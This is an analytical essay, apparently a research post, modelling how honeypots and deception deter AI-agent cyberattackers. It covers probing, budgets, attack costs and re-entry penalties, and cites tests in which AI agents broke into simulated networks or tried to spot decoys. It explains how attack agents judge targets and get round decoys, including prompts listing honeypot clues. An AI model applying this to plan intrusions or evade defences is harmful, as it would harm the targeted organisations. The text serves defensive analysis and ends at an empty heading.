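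The prosecutor commits to an investigation, and the judge knows how it works, but a company usually cannot prove to attackers how many real systems it has disguised. If attackers avoid the sign, the company gains by disguising one more system, and an attacker that understands this should trust the sign less. If the disguise were free, the company would end up disguising all 800 real systems. Only 160 of the 960 systems with the sign would then be honeypots, and none of the three attackers would avoid the sign.

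Making the disguise costly limits this temptation but does not restore the full benefit. Suppose that disguising a real system costs the sample defender from the basic game 1.1, and that the defender gains 11 whenever an attacker leaves a real system alone instead of compromising it. In equilibrium, the defender disguises just enough real systems to make the attacker indifferent between attacking a system that shows the sign and leaving it alone, and the attacker attacks 90 percent of the systems that show it. The disguise then prevents one attack in ten, which is worth 1.1 on average and equals its cost.

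The defender's real systems are therefore no better off than without the disguise. The honeypots that show the sign benefit instead, because attackers would otherwise avoid them but now attack nine in ten. Rowe and colleagues anticipated this effect when they wrote that real honeypots would become more effective if fake honeypots became common and stopped working. They also saw it as an advantage that their clues took so few of the defender's resources. But against an attacker that reasons about the defender's incentives, a disguise that takes fewer resources protects real systems less.

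### A fake security report for AI agents

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes the closest test of this idea on AI agents. Tracebit, which sells deception products, gave each agent an account with few permissions in a simulated company on AWS. The agent had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Every version of the environment contained some ordinary canaries, and in one version Tracebit also planted a fake penetration-test report that labeled real targets as canaries.

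Tracebit pooled the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. These agents reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some accepted the warnings and stopped early, although they could have exploited the targets.

The drop is too large to be chance, even with only about ten runs per model. Lack of time probably does not explain it either. In a November description of its test methods, Tracebit reports that an agent takes about 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise the simulated environment when it contains no deception. The company starts each run in a fresh copy of the environment and compares each technique with a control that uses the same model, prompt and time limit. It excludes runs that the model refused or its provider blocked, so safety refusals do not count as successes for the defender.

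The pooled figure leaves out three of the study's seven models, and at least one of those reacted very differently. OpenAI's Astra reached objectives sooner with the fake report than without it, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, possibly because an agent that doubts the report can use its list of supposed traps to find targets. Planting such a report may therefore help skeptical attackers.

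The three models also resisted better than the others when Tracebit combined the report with eight other techniques, most of which wasted the agent's time on false leads or slow tasks. Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Anthropic's Opus in 3 and the Chinese model GLM in 2, while the other four models never did. *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attack success fell by up to 91 percent. That figure is the drop in the average number of objectives reached per run under the combined techniques, from 2.48 to 0.23. The share of runs that reached any objective fell less, from 99 to 19 percent.

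### Why the report worked better than the formula allows

The agents in the test resembled the disposable agent because they lost very little by touching a canary. According to the formula, with the honeypot numbers used above, an informed attacker of this kind would ignore the warning if the defender had disguised even 1 percent of its real systems. In the test Tracebit reported, real targets were labeled as canaries, and four models still mostly stayed away from them.

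The likely reason is that the agents did not expect the disguise. The limit on s assumes that the attacker knows how many real systems show the sign, but the attacker acts on how many it believes do. An agent that has never considered that a security report might be false acts as if s were 0 and takes each label as proof of a canary, however many real targets the defender has labeled.

Shi and colleagues consider both attackers that know fake honeypots exist and attackers that don't. An attacker that doesn't know counts every fake as a real honeypot, and stays away when fakes and real honeypots together exceed a threshold with the same form as p*. An attacker that knows also considers that breaking into a fake still yields the value of a real system, so the same number of fakes deters it less.

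The agents may also have been more cautious than their potential losses justified. The disposable agent should attack even when it is 95 percent sure that a target is a trap. A language model may instead avoid a canary regardless of what it could gain by attacking, perhaps because its training or its task favors stealth. Tracebit's results do not show whether the agents were too cautious or trusted the report completely, and both may have contributed.

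If trust was the main cause, the effect may not last. In the example with 160 honeypots showing the sign, a disposable agent would start attacking if it suspected that even one in 200 real systems was disguised. Its operator could create that suspicion by adding one sentence to its instructions. Tracebit expects its research to enter models' training data soon, and has already found more capable models harder to deceive.

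## Probing and what it is worth

An attacker that distrusts a system's appearance can run a probe, a test to judge whether the system is a honeypot. In Carroll and Grosu's game, the attacker can attack, withdraw, or test the system first and then choose based on the result. Pawlick and Zhu replaced the test with evidence that a disguised system sometimes leaks. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) later solved this version in full in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. The attacker gets the evidence without using any resources, so the model shows how detection affects both players separately from the resources a probe would use.

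### Deception that leaks

The game adds a detector to the basic game. After the defender makes a system look busy or idle, the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. The attacker sees both this signal and the detector's result, updates its belief by Bayes' rule once for each, and then decides what to do.

The detector has a true-positive rate, β, which is the chance of an alarm when the system is disguised, and a false-positive rate, α, which is the chance of an alarm when it is not. Both players know these rates. The detector reacts to disguises rather than to honeypots as such, so an undisguised honeypot, which looks idle, sets off only false alarms. An alarm on a busy system therefore suggests a honeypot, while an alarm on an idle system suggests a real system in disguise.

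In the main example, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3, and the attacker is the sample attacker from the basic game, with an attack threshold of about 41 percent. The detector replaces that single threshold with five regimes:

| Honeypot share | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all systems look busy, or all idle | Attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | Makes all systems look busy | Attacks everything |
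| 19% to 67% | Randomizes | Uses the alarm, with some randomizing |
| 67% to 83% | Makes all systems look idle | Attacks nothing |
| Above 83% | Makes all systems look busy, or all idle | Attacks nothing |

When honeypots are rare, the attacker ignores the detector. If 15 percent of systems are honeypots and all systems look busy, an alarm raises the probability of a honeypot to only about 35 percent, which is below the attacker's threshold.

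The middle regime has no equilibrium in which all systems look the same (a pooling equilibrium). Suppose that every system looks busy and the attacker attacks unless it sees an alarm. A honeypot then attracts an attack only one time in ten. If the defender left that honeypot idle, the detector would raise a false alarm three times in ten, and each time the attacker would take the honeypot for a disguised real system and attack it. The defender therefore gains by leaving the honeypot idle.

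Both players randomize instead. When 28 percent of systems are honeypots, the defender leaves about half of the honeypots idle and makes about 9 percent of the real systems look idle. The attacker believes the signal if there is no alarm and usually acts against it if there is one. As a result, the attacker attacks three in four real systems and one in four honeypots, and the defender can't change those rates by choosing different signals.

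### When detection helps the defender

*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) reports that evidence always benefits the attacker. More surprisingly, in both papers it sometimes benefits the defender too.

The sample defender's payoffs show why. With 28 percent honeypots and no detector, the attacker attacks every system, and the defender's average payoff per system is −5.80. With the detector, the average rises to −4.87. The attacker leaves a quarter of the real systems alone, partly because of false alarms, and each real system left alone is worth 11 to the defender. The defender also observes fewer attacks on honeypots, but each observed attack is worth only 5.

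The benefit disappears once the defender has enough honeypots to deter the attacker. With a honeypot share of 41 percent, the defender would average 0.59 without the detector but about −3.77 with it. To deter every attack again, it would have to raise the share above 67 percent, from about two honeypots for every three real systems to about two for every one. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks. That advice suits a defender that has few honeypots and faces an attacker that would otherwise attack everything.

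The balance between the detector's two kinds of error also affects how often the defender signals truthfully. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if β is greater than 1 − α, meaning it catches disguises more often than it clears honest systems, and conservative if β is smaller. They prove that the defender's signals are mostly true with an aggressive detector and mostly false with a conservative one. If the attacker's gain and loss are equal, the defender in the middle regime signals truthfully for 75 percent of systems with the example's detector, but for only 18 percent with a conservative detector that has β = 0.8 and α = 0.1.

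Signals that are mostly false don't necessarily fool the attacker, because in equilibrium it knows how often they are false. The numerical results suggest that, among detectors with the same difference between β and α, the attacker does best with one that misses disguises as often as it raises false alarms.

### The value of one probe

Suppose now that the attacker chooses whether to probe. The defender makes every honeypot look real and leaves its real systems as they are, so detecting a disguise is the same as detecting a honeypot. The probe flags a honeypot with probability 0.8 and a real system with probability 0.1. Before probing, the attacker believes a honeypot and a real system are equally likely, so p = 0.5.

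Out of 100 such systems, 50 are real and 50 are honeypots. The probe clears 45 of the real systems and 10 of the honeypots. An attacker that attacks only the cleared systems therefore expects, per system,

0.45(v − c) − 0.10(c + f).

The table compares this with attacking every system. It leaves out the cost of the probe.

| Attacker | Expected gain without probing | Expected gain when attacking only cleared systems | Difference |
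|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 0 | 28 | +28 |
| Traceable agent | 19 | 38.45 | +19.45 |
| Disposable agent | 48.5 | 44.35 | −4.15 |

The probe is worth up to 28 to the skilled human and up to 19.45 to the traceable agent. The disposable agent does worse if it acts on the probe's result. Over the 100 systems, it saves 80 by avoiding 40 honeypots at 2 each but loses 495 by skipping five real systems worth 99 each.

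A flagged system is a honeypot with probability 0.4/0.45, or about 89 percent. The disposable agent should attack whenever that probability is below 98 percent, so it should attack even if the probe flags the system. Since the result wouldn't change its decision, it has no reason to run the probe.

A probe has value only if its result can change the attacker's decision. Either a flag must raise the attacker's belief that the system is a honeypot above the threshold for staying away, or a clean result must lower it below that threshold. This probe is useful to the skilled human when 11 to 82 percent of systems are honeypots, to the traceable agent when 17 to 88 percent are, and to the disposable agent when 86 to 99.6 percent are. Even at the most favorable share, the probe is worth at most about 1.4 to the disposable agent, little more than the cost of an attack.

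AI makes probing easier, which encourages attackers to check for honeypots, but it also makes mistakes less harmful to them, which gives them less reason to check. The traceable agent can probe easily but still loses a lot when it makes a mistake, so it has the strongest reason to probe often.

Probing also makes deterrence more expensive because the defender needs more honeypots. Without a probe, the skilled human stays away once there is more than one honeypot per real system. With a probe, this attacker keeps attacking the systems that the probe clears until there are more than 4.5 honeypots per real system. A company with six real servers would need 28 honeypots instead of seven to deter this attacker.

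The defender can respond by changing its signals, but this helps only a little. If it can also disguise real systems at no cost, and the probe detects those disguises equally well, the equilibrium from the game with evidence applies. The skilled human's expected gain at p = 0.5 then falls from 28 to about 25.

### Combining probes

The effect of several probes is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of a honeypot divided by the probability of a real system. A honeypot passes the probe 20 percent of the time and a real system 90 percent of the time, so each clean result multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8.

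If the odds of a honeypot start out even, one clean result lowers the probability to 18 percent, two to 4.7 percent, and three to 1.1 percent. Even if nine in ten systems are honeypots, three clean results lower it to 9 percent.

This holds only if the probes' errors are independent. Suppose a probe misses a fifth of honeypots because they lack the feature it tests for. A second run will miss the same ones, so a second clean result leaves the probability of a honeypot at 18 percent. Repeating a probe helps only when its errors are random, as when network delays disturb a measurement. Different probes can also miss the same honeypots, especially those that are complete working systems.

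Additional probes also add less than the first. The skilled human's expected gain is 28 with one probe, about 34.7 with three independent probes, and 40 with a perfect test. With three probes, the best strategy is to attack systems that at most one probe flags. Agents that share results can also probe a sample of systems to estimate the honeypot share of the network.

### Probes that raise an alarm

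The calculation so far leaves out the risk that the defender detects a probe. Any contact with a honeypot is suspicious, so probing one can reveal the attacker before it attacks anything. *Honeypot-Based Cyber Deception Against Malicious Reconnaissance via Hypergame Theory*, by Anwar, Zhu and colleagues, distinguishes active probing, in which the attacker sends messages to a system, from passive monitoring of network traffic. Active probing gives the attacker more information, but it takes more resources and the defender can easily detect it. The paper's model subtracts 10 from the attacker's payoff for active probing and 3 for passive monitoring.

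If probing a honeypot triggered the full honeypot penalty, the skilled human's expected gain would fall from 28 to 4. Probing would still save the human the cost of attacking the honeypots it flags, but the human would already have incurred the penalty on all of them. The traceable agent would gain nothing from probing, because probing could save only its attack cost, which is just 1.

A defender that watches for probes can therefore discourage the attackers with the most to hide. This works better inside a company's network than on the open internet, where one more probe reveals little. It also has little effect on disposable agents, which have no reason to probe.

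### How well AI agents recognize honeypots

A probe that flags 80 percent of honeypots and 10 percent of real systems may be better than an AI agent's own judgment. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents could recognize honeypots that used a language model to imitate the replies of 16 web applications. They gave each agent a goal, such as deleting a database table, and told it that it could report a honeypot and leave. They also ran the agents against real versions of the applications to measure false alarms.

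On average, the agents recognized only 24 percent of the honeypots run by language models, although they caught simple rule-based ones at a very high rate. Some agents also mistook real applications for honeypots. In one configuration, Google's Gemini CLI flagged 33 percent of honeypots and 26 percent of real applications.

For the skilled human at p = 0.5, a probe with those error rates would be worth 2.8 instead of 28. The traceable agent would do better to ignore the probe, because acting on its result would reduce the agent's expected gain from 19 to about 16. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models may judge better. Instructions also matter. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI penetration tester that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt listed clues, and in 19 percent without them.

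Failing to recognize a honeypot also takes up an agent's time. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the honeypots run by language models, compared with 30.7 to the rule-based ones. An attacker with a limited budget could have sent those requests to a real target.

### An attacker with a few dollars to spend

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tests how an AI attacker should spend a fixed budget when some of its targets are honeypots. The experiment used an isolated network of 8 honeypots and 12 real machines with deliberate vulnerabilities. The attacker ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, an inexpensive model released in January 2025. Each run had a budget of $1 to $5 for tokens, the units of text for which providers charge.

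Before attacking, the agent checked machines from outside and rejected those that looked too much like honeypots. It then ranked the rest by score. A machine scored higher if it looked real and had a severe vulnerability, and lower if it might be a honeypot or the agent had already spent part of the budget on it. The deduction for money already spent grew whenever the agent was spending too fast. After breaking into a machine, the agent checked again and moved on if it seemed to be a honeypot.

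The outside check rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines. Two simpler checks each caught three honeypots and wrongly rejected one real machine. The check after entry correctly classified all 16 cases, eight honeypots and eight real machines, and cut the average amount wasted on a honeypot by about 92 percent. That result probably overstates how well the check would work elsewhere, because the researchers configured the real machines and the honeypots to differ in the feature it measured.

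Xie and colleagues compared the full method with choosing targets at random and with dividing the budget equally among the machines. They ran each method three times at each budget. The table gives the total number of real machines confirmed in the three runs. This attacker could break into at most four of the real machines, so the highest possible total was 12.

| Budget per run | Full method | Equal division | Random choice |
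|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| $4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| $5 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

With a $1 budget, the agent could barely finish one successful attack, so choosing better targets made no difference. The full method did better at budgets of $3 and above, but with only three runs per budget, a lead of two machines could be partly luck.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time at the $5 budget. Without the outside check, the agent still confirmed 10 machines over three runs, but it spent about $0.61 per run on honeypots instead of $0.18. Without the check after entry, it confirmed eight. Without the rule that lowers a machine's score as the agent spends money on it, the agent confirmed only one, because it kept spending on the same targets. In this test, knowing when to give up on a machine mattered more than recognizing honeypots in advance.

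### Why a budget makes probing worthwhile again

The attacker in this experiment resembles the disposable agent, since it loses only the money spent on the attack when it hits a honeypot. The earlier calculation suggests that such an agent shouldn't bother to probe, but that calculation assumes the agent can afford to attack every system it finds.

Suppose instead that the disposable agent has a budget of 100, each attack costs 1, and there are more systems than it can attack, half of them honeypots. If it attacks without checking, it hits 50 real systems. If it first runs the 0.8/0.1 probe at a cost of 0.1, it attacks only the 55 percent of systems that pass and spends an average of 0.65 per system. The same budget covers about 154 systems, and the agent hits about 69 real ones.

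A binding budget works like a higher attack cost because money spent on one system cannot be spent on another. In this example, one more unit of budget would bring in about 69, so the agent should treat each attack as if it cost 69 instead of 1. The honeypot probability below which it should attack then falls from 0.98 to about 0.31. It should therefore skip a flagged system, which has a 0.89 probability of being a honeypot, and attack a cleared one, which has a 0.18 probability.

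Under a binding budget, the probe must also cost less than p(β − α) times as much as an attack to be worthwhile, which is 35 percent of the attack's cost in this example. *Thwarting Cyber-Attack Reconnaissance with Inconsistency and Deception* (Rowe and Goh, 2007) makes a similar argument about time. It concludes that an attacker looking for any vulnerable machine should almost always test first, because breaking in usually takes much longer than testing, and notes that this also applies to automated attacks. If AI makes attacks faster but not probes, the advantage of testing shrinks.

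The budgets in Xie and colleagues' experiment were small enough to force a choice among 20 machines. But even with a $5 budget, honeypots used up only about 4 percent of the money under any of the three methods. In the tests by Vero and colleagues, a typical encounter between an agent and a honeypot often cost less than $1. At that price, an operator could attack all 20 machines for about $20. A disposable agent would then have no reason to check which machines were real, unless time or access was also limited.

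## What changes when an attack costs almost nothing

A dollar spent on one honeypot is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into a whole company. Better figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest test network, without human help in every run they completed. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, unlike an earlier, weaker test network.

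GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are less capable but cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices on the earlier network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt, whether or not the attack succeeds, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps.

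Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. If the cost of hacking fell at the average rate, the $168 attack would cost about $13 by the end of 2027. It may fall at a different rate, because the benchmarks behind the estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill, as Roodman (2026) notes in *The plunging price of thought*.

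### What the prices leave out

The AISI figures cover only the use of the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists conditions that helped the attacker: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. A real attacker would first have to gain that access, for instance by buying a stolen login or tricking an employee. It would also need servers to work from, and a person to choose targets and turn access into money.

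*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) allows a rough comparison with human labor. It models a ransomware group of ten people who carry out 200 attacks a year. About 6.4 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success brings in $165,000. The average attempt therefore earns about $10,600, or $8,400 after the ransomware supplier takes a fifth. At the paper's assumed salary of $30,000 for a Russian security professional, labor costs $1,500 per attempt, which is 18 percent of that $8,400. Computing at $168 per attempt would be 2 percent. The running example's attack costs of 20 and 1, against a target value of 100, are therefore about the right size.

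The remaining human work limits how far the total cost can fall. If the ransomware group still needed a tenth of its labor, the low end of Anthropic's estimate of the human share of work in the GTG-1002 campaign, each attempt would cost at least $150 in wages, however cheap the computing became.

Harder targets also take more computing power to attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rises with the logarithm of the computing power used, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. Attacking a well-defended network therefore costs more than attacking a neglected one, even with the same model.

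### Cheaper attacks and smaller penalties

The table shows how cheaper attacks affect deterrence when every system looks the same. The last column gives the number of honeypots a company with six real servers would need to deter each attacker.

| Attacker | Attack cost (c) | Honeypot penalty (f) | Attack threshold (p*) | Honeypots per real system at the threshold | Honeypots needed for six real servers |
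|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 20 | 60 | 0.50 | 1 | 7 |
| Traceable agent | 1 | 60 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Disposable agent | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 49.5 | 298 |

If the attack cost falls from 20 to 1, the company needs three more honeypots. If the penalty also falls, it needs nearly 300, which is more than most companies with six servers would consider.

Making attacks free would change little for an attacker with a penalty of 60. With c at 0, the threshold is 100/160, or about 0.63, and the company still needs only 11 honeypots. But if the disposable agent's attack cost fell another 13-fold while its penalty stayed at 1, the number of honeypots per real system would rise from 49.5 to about 93.

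A high attack cost could also sustain deterrence. Deterring a human with an attack cost of 20 and a penalty of only 1 would require 3.8 honeypots per real system, far fewer than deterring the disposable agent. But the attack cost depends largely on the price of AI, which the defender does not control. When that cost is close to zero, deterrence depends almost entirely on the penalty.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, are more hopeful about deterring automated mass attackers. In their model, an attacker continues as long as pqV − C is positive. Here p is the perceived chance of reaching the asset, q is how authentic and useful the attacker expects the asset to be, V is its value to the attacker and C is the cost of the operation. Decoys can raise C and lower both p and q. The paper argues that a modest extra cost or some doubt about authenticity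 is enough to deter mass attackers, because the value they expect from each target is low or uncertain.

That is right when the value is low compared with the cost. If a target were worth 2 to the disposable agent, the agent's threshold would be one third, and one honeypot for every two real systems would make it indifferent. But if the attack cost then fell 13-fold, the company would need about 1.8 honeypots per real system. With a value of 100 and a cost of 1, the decoys must push pq below 1 percent, which requires near certainty that the target is worthless.

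### Where the penalty comes from

For an attacker inside a company's network, much of the honeypot penalty is the cost of getting back in after the defender has thrown it out. Suppose that touching a decoy leads to expulsion with probability d, and that returning costs r, the re-entry cost. For each system attacked, the campaign then earns on average

(1 − h)v − c − hdr.

The attacker gains v from each real system, pays c every time, and pays r whenever a decoy gets it expelled. In the basic game, the corresponding average was (1 − h)v − c − hf, so

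f = dr.

The campaign stops paying once the honeypot share h exceeds (v − c)/(v + dr). With v = 100, c = 1 and d = 0.9, the re-entry cost has a very large effect:

| Re-entry cost (r) | Penalty (f = dr) | Honeypot share needed | Honeypots per real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 95% | 18 |
| 50 | 45 | 68% | 2.2 |
| 500 | 450 | 18% | 0.22 |

With the same value of d, the traceable agent's penalty of 60 corresponds to a re-entry cost of about 67, and the disposable agent's penalty of 1 corresponds to a re-entry cost of about 1.1.

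The chance of expulsion matters as much as the re-entry cost, because the penalty is their product. If nobody acts on the alarms, d is 0 and the attacker loses only its attack cost, however high the re-entry cost. The defender must also act before the attacker gets what it came for. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) describes a breach, investigated by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a person using AI got through a company's network in under 10 hours, when several human attackers would have needed about two weeks. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would have had time to expel the human attackers, but not the person using AI.

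Monitoring real systems adds to the effect of decoys. If an attack on a real system also led to expulsion one time in ten, the honeypot share needed at r = 500 would fall from 18 percent to about 10 percent.

The formula assumes a campaign large enough to make returning worthwhile. On a small network, an attacker may prefer to leave for good after its first expulsion. Suppose a company has six real servers and two honeypots, and r is 500. An attacker already inside that chooses servers at random can expect to take about 2.2 real ones before the defender expels it, for a gain of about 220. Attacking is worthwhile because the attacker never has to pay to return.

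An attacker still outside would have to pay 500 to earn that 220, so it would stay away. Without the honeypots, it could take all six servers and gain 594, so entry would be worthwhile. On a network of this size, then, a high re-entry cost deters attackers still outside but has little effect on those already inside.

### What makes a return expensive

An attacker may use an exploit (a working way to take advantage of a software flaw) that few others know. If a honeypot records it, the vendor can fix the flaw, and the attacker loses the exploit everywhere. How much this loss adds to r depends on how easily AI can find another exploit.

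Recent test results are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models tried to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes an evaluation by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Nine frontier models scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library.

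Open-weight models are weaker at this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* covers a test of 41 tasks on flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

Access to the model can also be part of the re-entry cost. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an operator with a flagged account loses some of the model's usefulness until it obtains a clean one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

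An attacker using an open-weight model has no account to lose, and AISI points out that developers cannot ban users once the weights are public. For now, though, open-weight models are worse than closed ones at replacing a lost exploit. This disadvantage may not last long, since AISI put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones in mid-2026.

Access to the victim's network is another part of r, and the defender has some control over it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress. If a company expels an intruder but leaves a stolen password valid or a back door open, the next agent can get in for almost nothing. RAND notes that such reuse also makes it harder to identify who is responsible.

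Legal risk is hard to quantify, and it depends on who the attacker is. A criminal who leaves evidence in a honeypot may risk prison if the police where they live will cooperate with the victim's country. A government hacking team has less reason to fear arrest, but if it is discovered it can still lose servers and methods that it would like to reuse.

The computing parts of r will become cheaper as the attack does, but an undisclosed exploit, a trusted account or a hidden identity may keep its value much longer. The same operator can therefore resemble the traceable agent when it uses its best exploit and the disposable agent when it tries a list of stolen passwords.

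### A honeypot is a false positive

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each victim. Mass phishing is scalable because sending ten million emails costs little more than sending five million. An attacker who researches each victim reaches far fewer people, so they must find unusually valuable ones. Herley argues that this works only if the value is visible from outside and concentrated in a few targets.

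Picking profitable targets is difficult. In a 2012 paper on Nigerian email scams, Herley argued that an implausible opening message helps the scammer because it puts off false positives, the people who would exchange many emails but never pay. His later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* generalizes the argument. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, it must find a feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. For comparison, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times more likely to be positive for a woman with cancer than for one without.

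A honeypot is a false positive that the defender has made on purpose. An attacker loses c on an ordinary false positive, which is a real but worthless system, and c + f on a honeypot. Suppose an attacker can reach 100 systems, of which two contain data worth 100 each and the rest contain nothing of value. The skilled human would spend 2,000 to attack them all and gain 200, so the defender needs no honeypot to deter them. The traceable agent would spend 100 and make a profit of 100. If two of the worthless systems were honeypots, the agent would lose another 120, leaving it with a net loss of 20.

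This example needs far fewer honeypots than the earlier ones because ordinary false positives already use up half of the agent's income. The disposable agent would still make a profit of 2 if all 98 worthless systems were honeypots, since it would gain 200, pay 100 for the attacks and lose 98 in penalties.

### Herley's conclusions when tailored attacks are cheap

Herley classed spear-phishing, in which the attacker writes to one person using information about them, as non-scalable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) shows that a language model can write such an email from the victim's public social media posts for $0.002 to $0.004. The attack is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, since twice as many emails cost twice as much, but writing a million of them would cost only $2,000 to $4,000. Herley's conclusion that tailored attacks reach few people depended on a high cost per victim,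 which the definition does not require.

Cheaper attacks also let an attacker tolerate more false positives. If the cost of an attack fell 13-fold, the attacker in Herley's example could break even with one success in 260 attacks instead of one in 20. The feature it looks for would need to be only 38 times more common among profitable targets than among others. A second 13-fold fall would reduce that to three times. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more generally that low success rates remain profitable when attackers can make very many attempts.

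Less valuable victims then become worth attacking. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish for about $0.70. If a small business paid $500 to recover its files, one success in about 700 runs would cover the computing costs. Human gangs have favored prominent victims, but the paper predicts that attackers will turn to smaller ones that were once unprofitable. In Herley's account, being unremarkable protected most people, but that protection will weaken.

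Herley's argument about turning access into money holds up better. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs people willing to pass the money on, and Herley found that the supply of such people limited the business more than the supply of stolen passwords did. AI does not obviously remove that limit. Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim sends the payment, but victims' willingness to pay is also limited. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* cites an estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024. If many more attackers compete for a similar total, the average income from an attack will fall, and even a small honeypot penalty may make some attacks unprofitable. Spies who want the data itself do not face these limits.

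Breaking in may also be easier than what comes after it. Chee reports that the security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten frontier models in a study released in August, and all ten broke into its test system. At least half then struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems. An attacker encounters decoys inside a network at this later stage, after it has already spent some effort getting in.

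Reaching many targets also makes an attacker easier to notice. Herley observed that mass attacks alert defenders and attract competitors who copy them. AI can make attacks harder to connect by varying the wording and code of each one. But an operator that attacks thousands of networks will still touch decoys in some of them. Whether that hurts the operator depends on how quickly defenders share what the decoys record, and on whether information about the mistake reaches its other agents first.

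## What changes when many agents attack at once

Attackers who use cheap agents usually use many of them. The larger number makes contact with a decoy more likely, but each contact matters less to the attacker because the agents cost little. Agents working in parallel can also learn from one another and act before the defender responds.

### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose that agents choose systems at random from a large network with honeypot share h. Each contact misses the decoys with probability 1 − h, so the probability that at least one of n contacts hits a decoy is

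1 − (1 − h)^n.

If 5 percent of systems are honeypots, the probability of hitting at least one is 64 percent after 20 contacts and over 99 percent after 100. This risk depends on the total number of contacts, so 100 agents making one contact each run the same risk as one agent making 100. But more agents trigger the first alarm sooner. The first hit comes on average at the twentieth contact. At one contact a minute per agent, a single agent reaches it in 20 minutes and a fleet of 50 in 24 seconds.

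Detection therefore takes far fewer honeypots than deterrence. A network of 950 real systems and 50 honeypots would deter none of the three attackers in the running example, whose thresholds are 0.50 or higher. It would almost certainly detect any of them that made 100 contacts.

The formula overstates the risk when agents keep returning to the same systems. If 100 contacts reach only 20 different systems, the probability of hitting a honeypot is 64 percent again. Recognizing decoys reduces the risk less than revisiting does. Vero and colleagues measured an average recognition rate of 24 percent. If agents avoided that share of the honeypots, 100 contacts would still hit at least one about 98 percent of the time.

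### The Hugging Face intrusion

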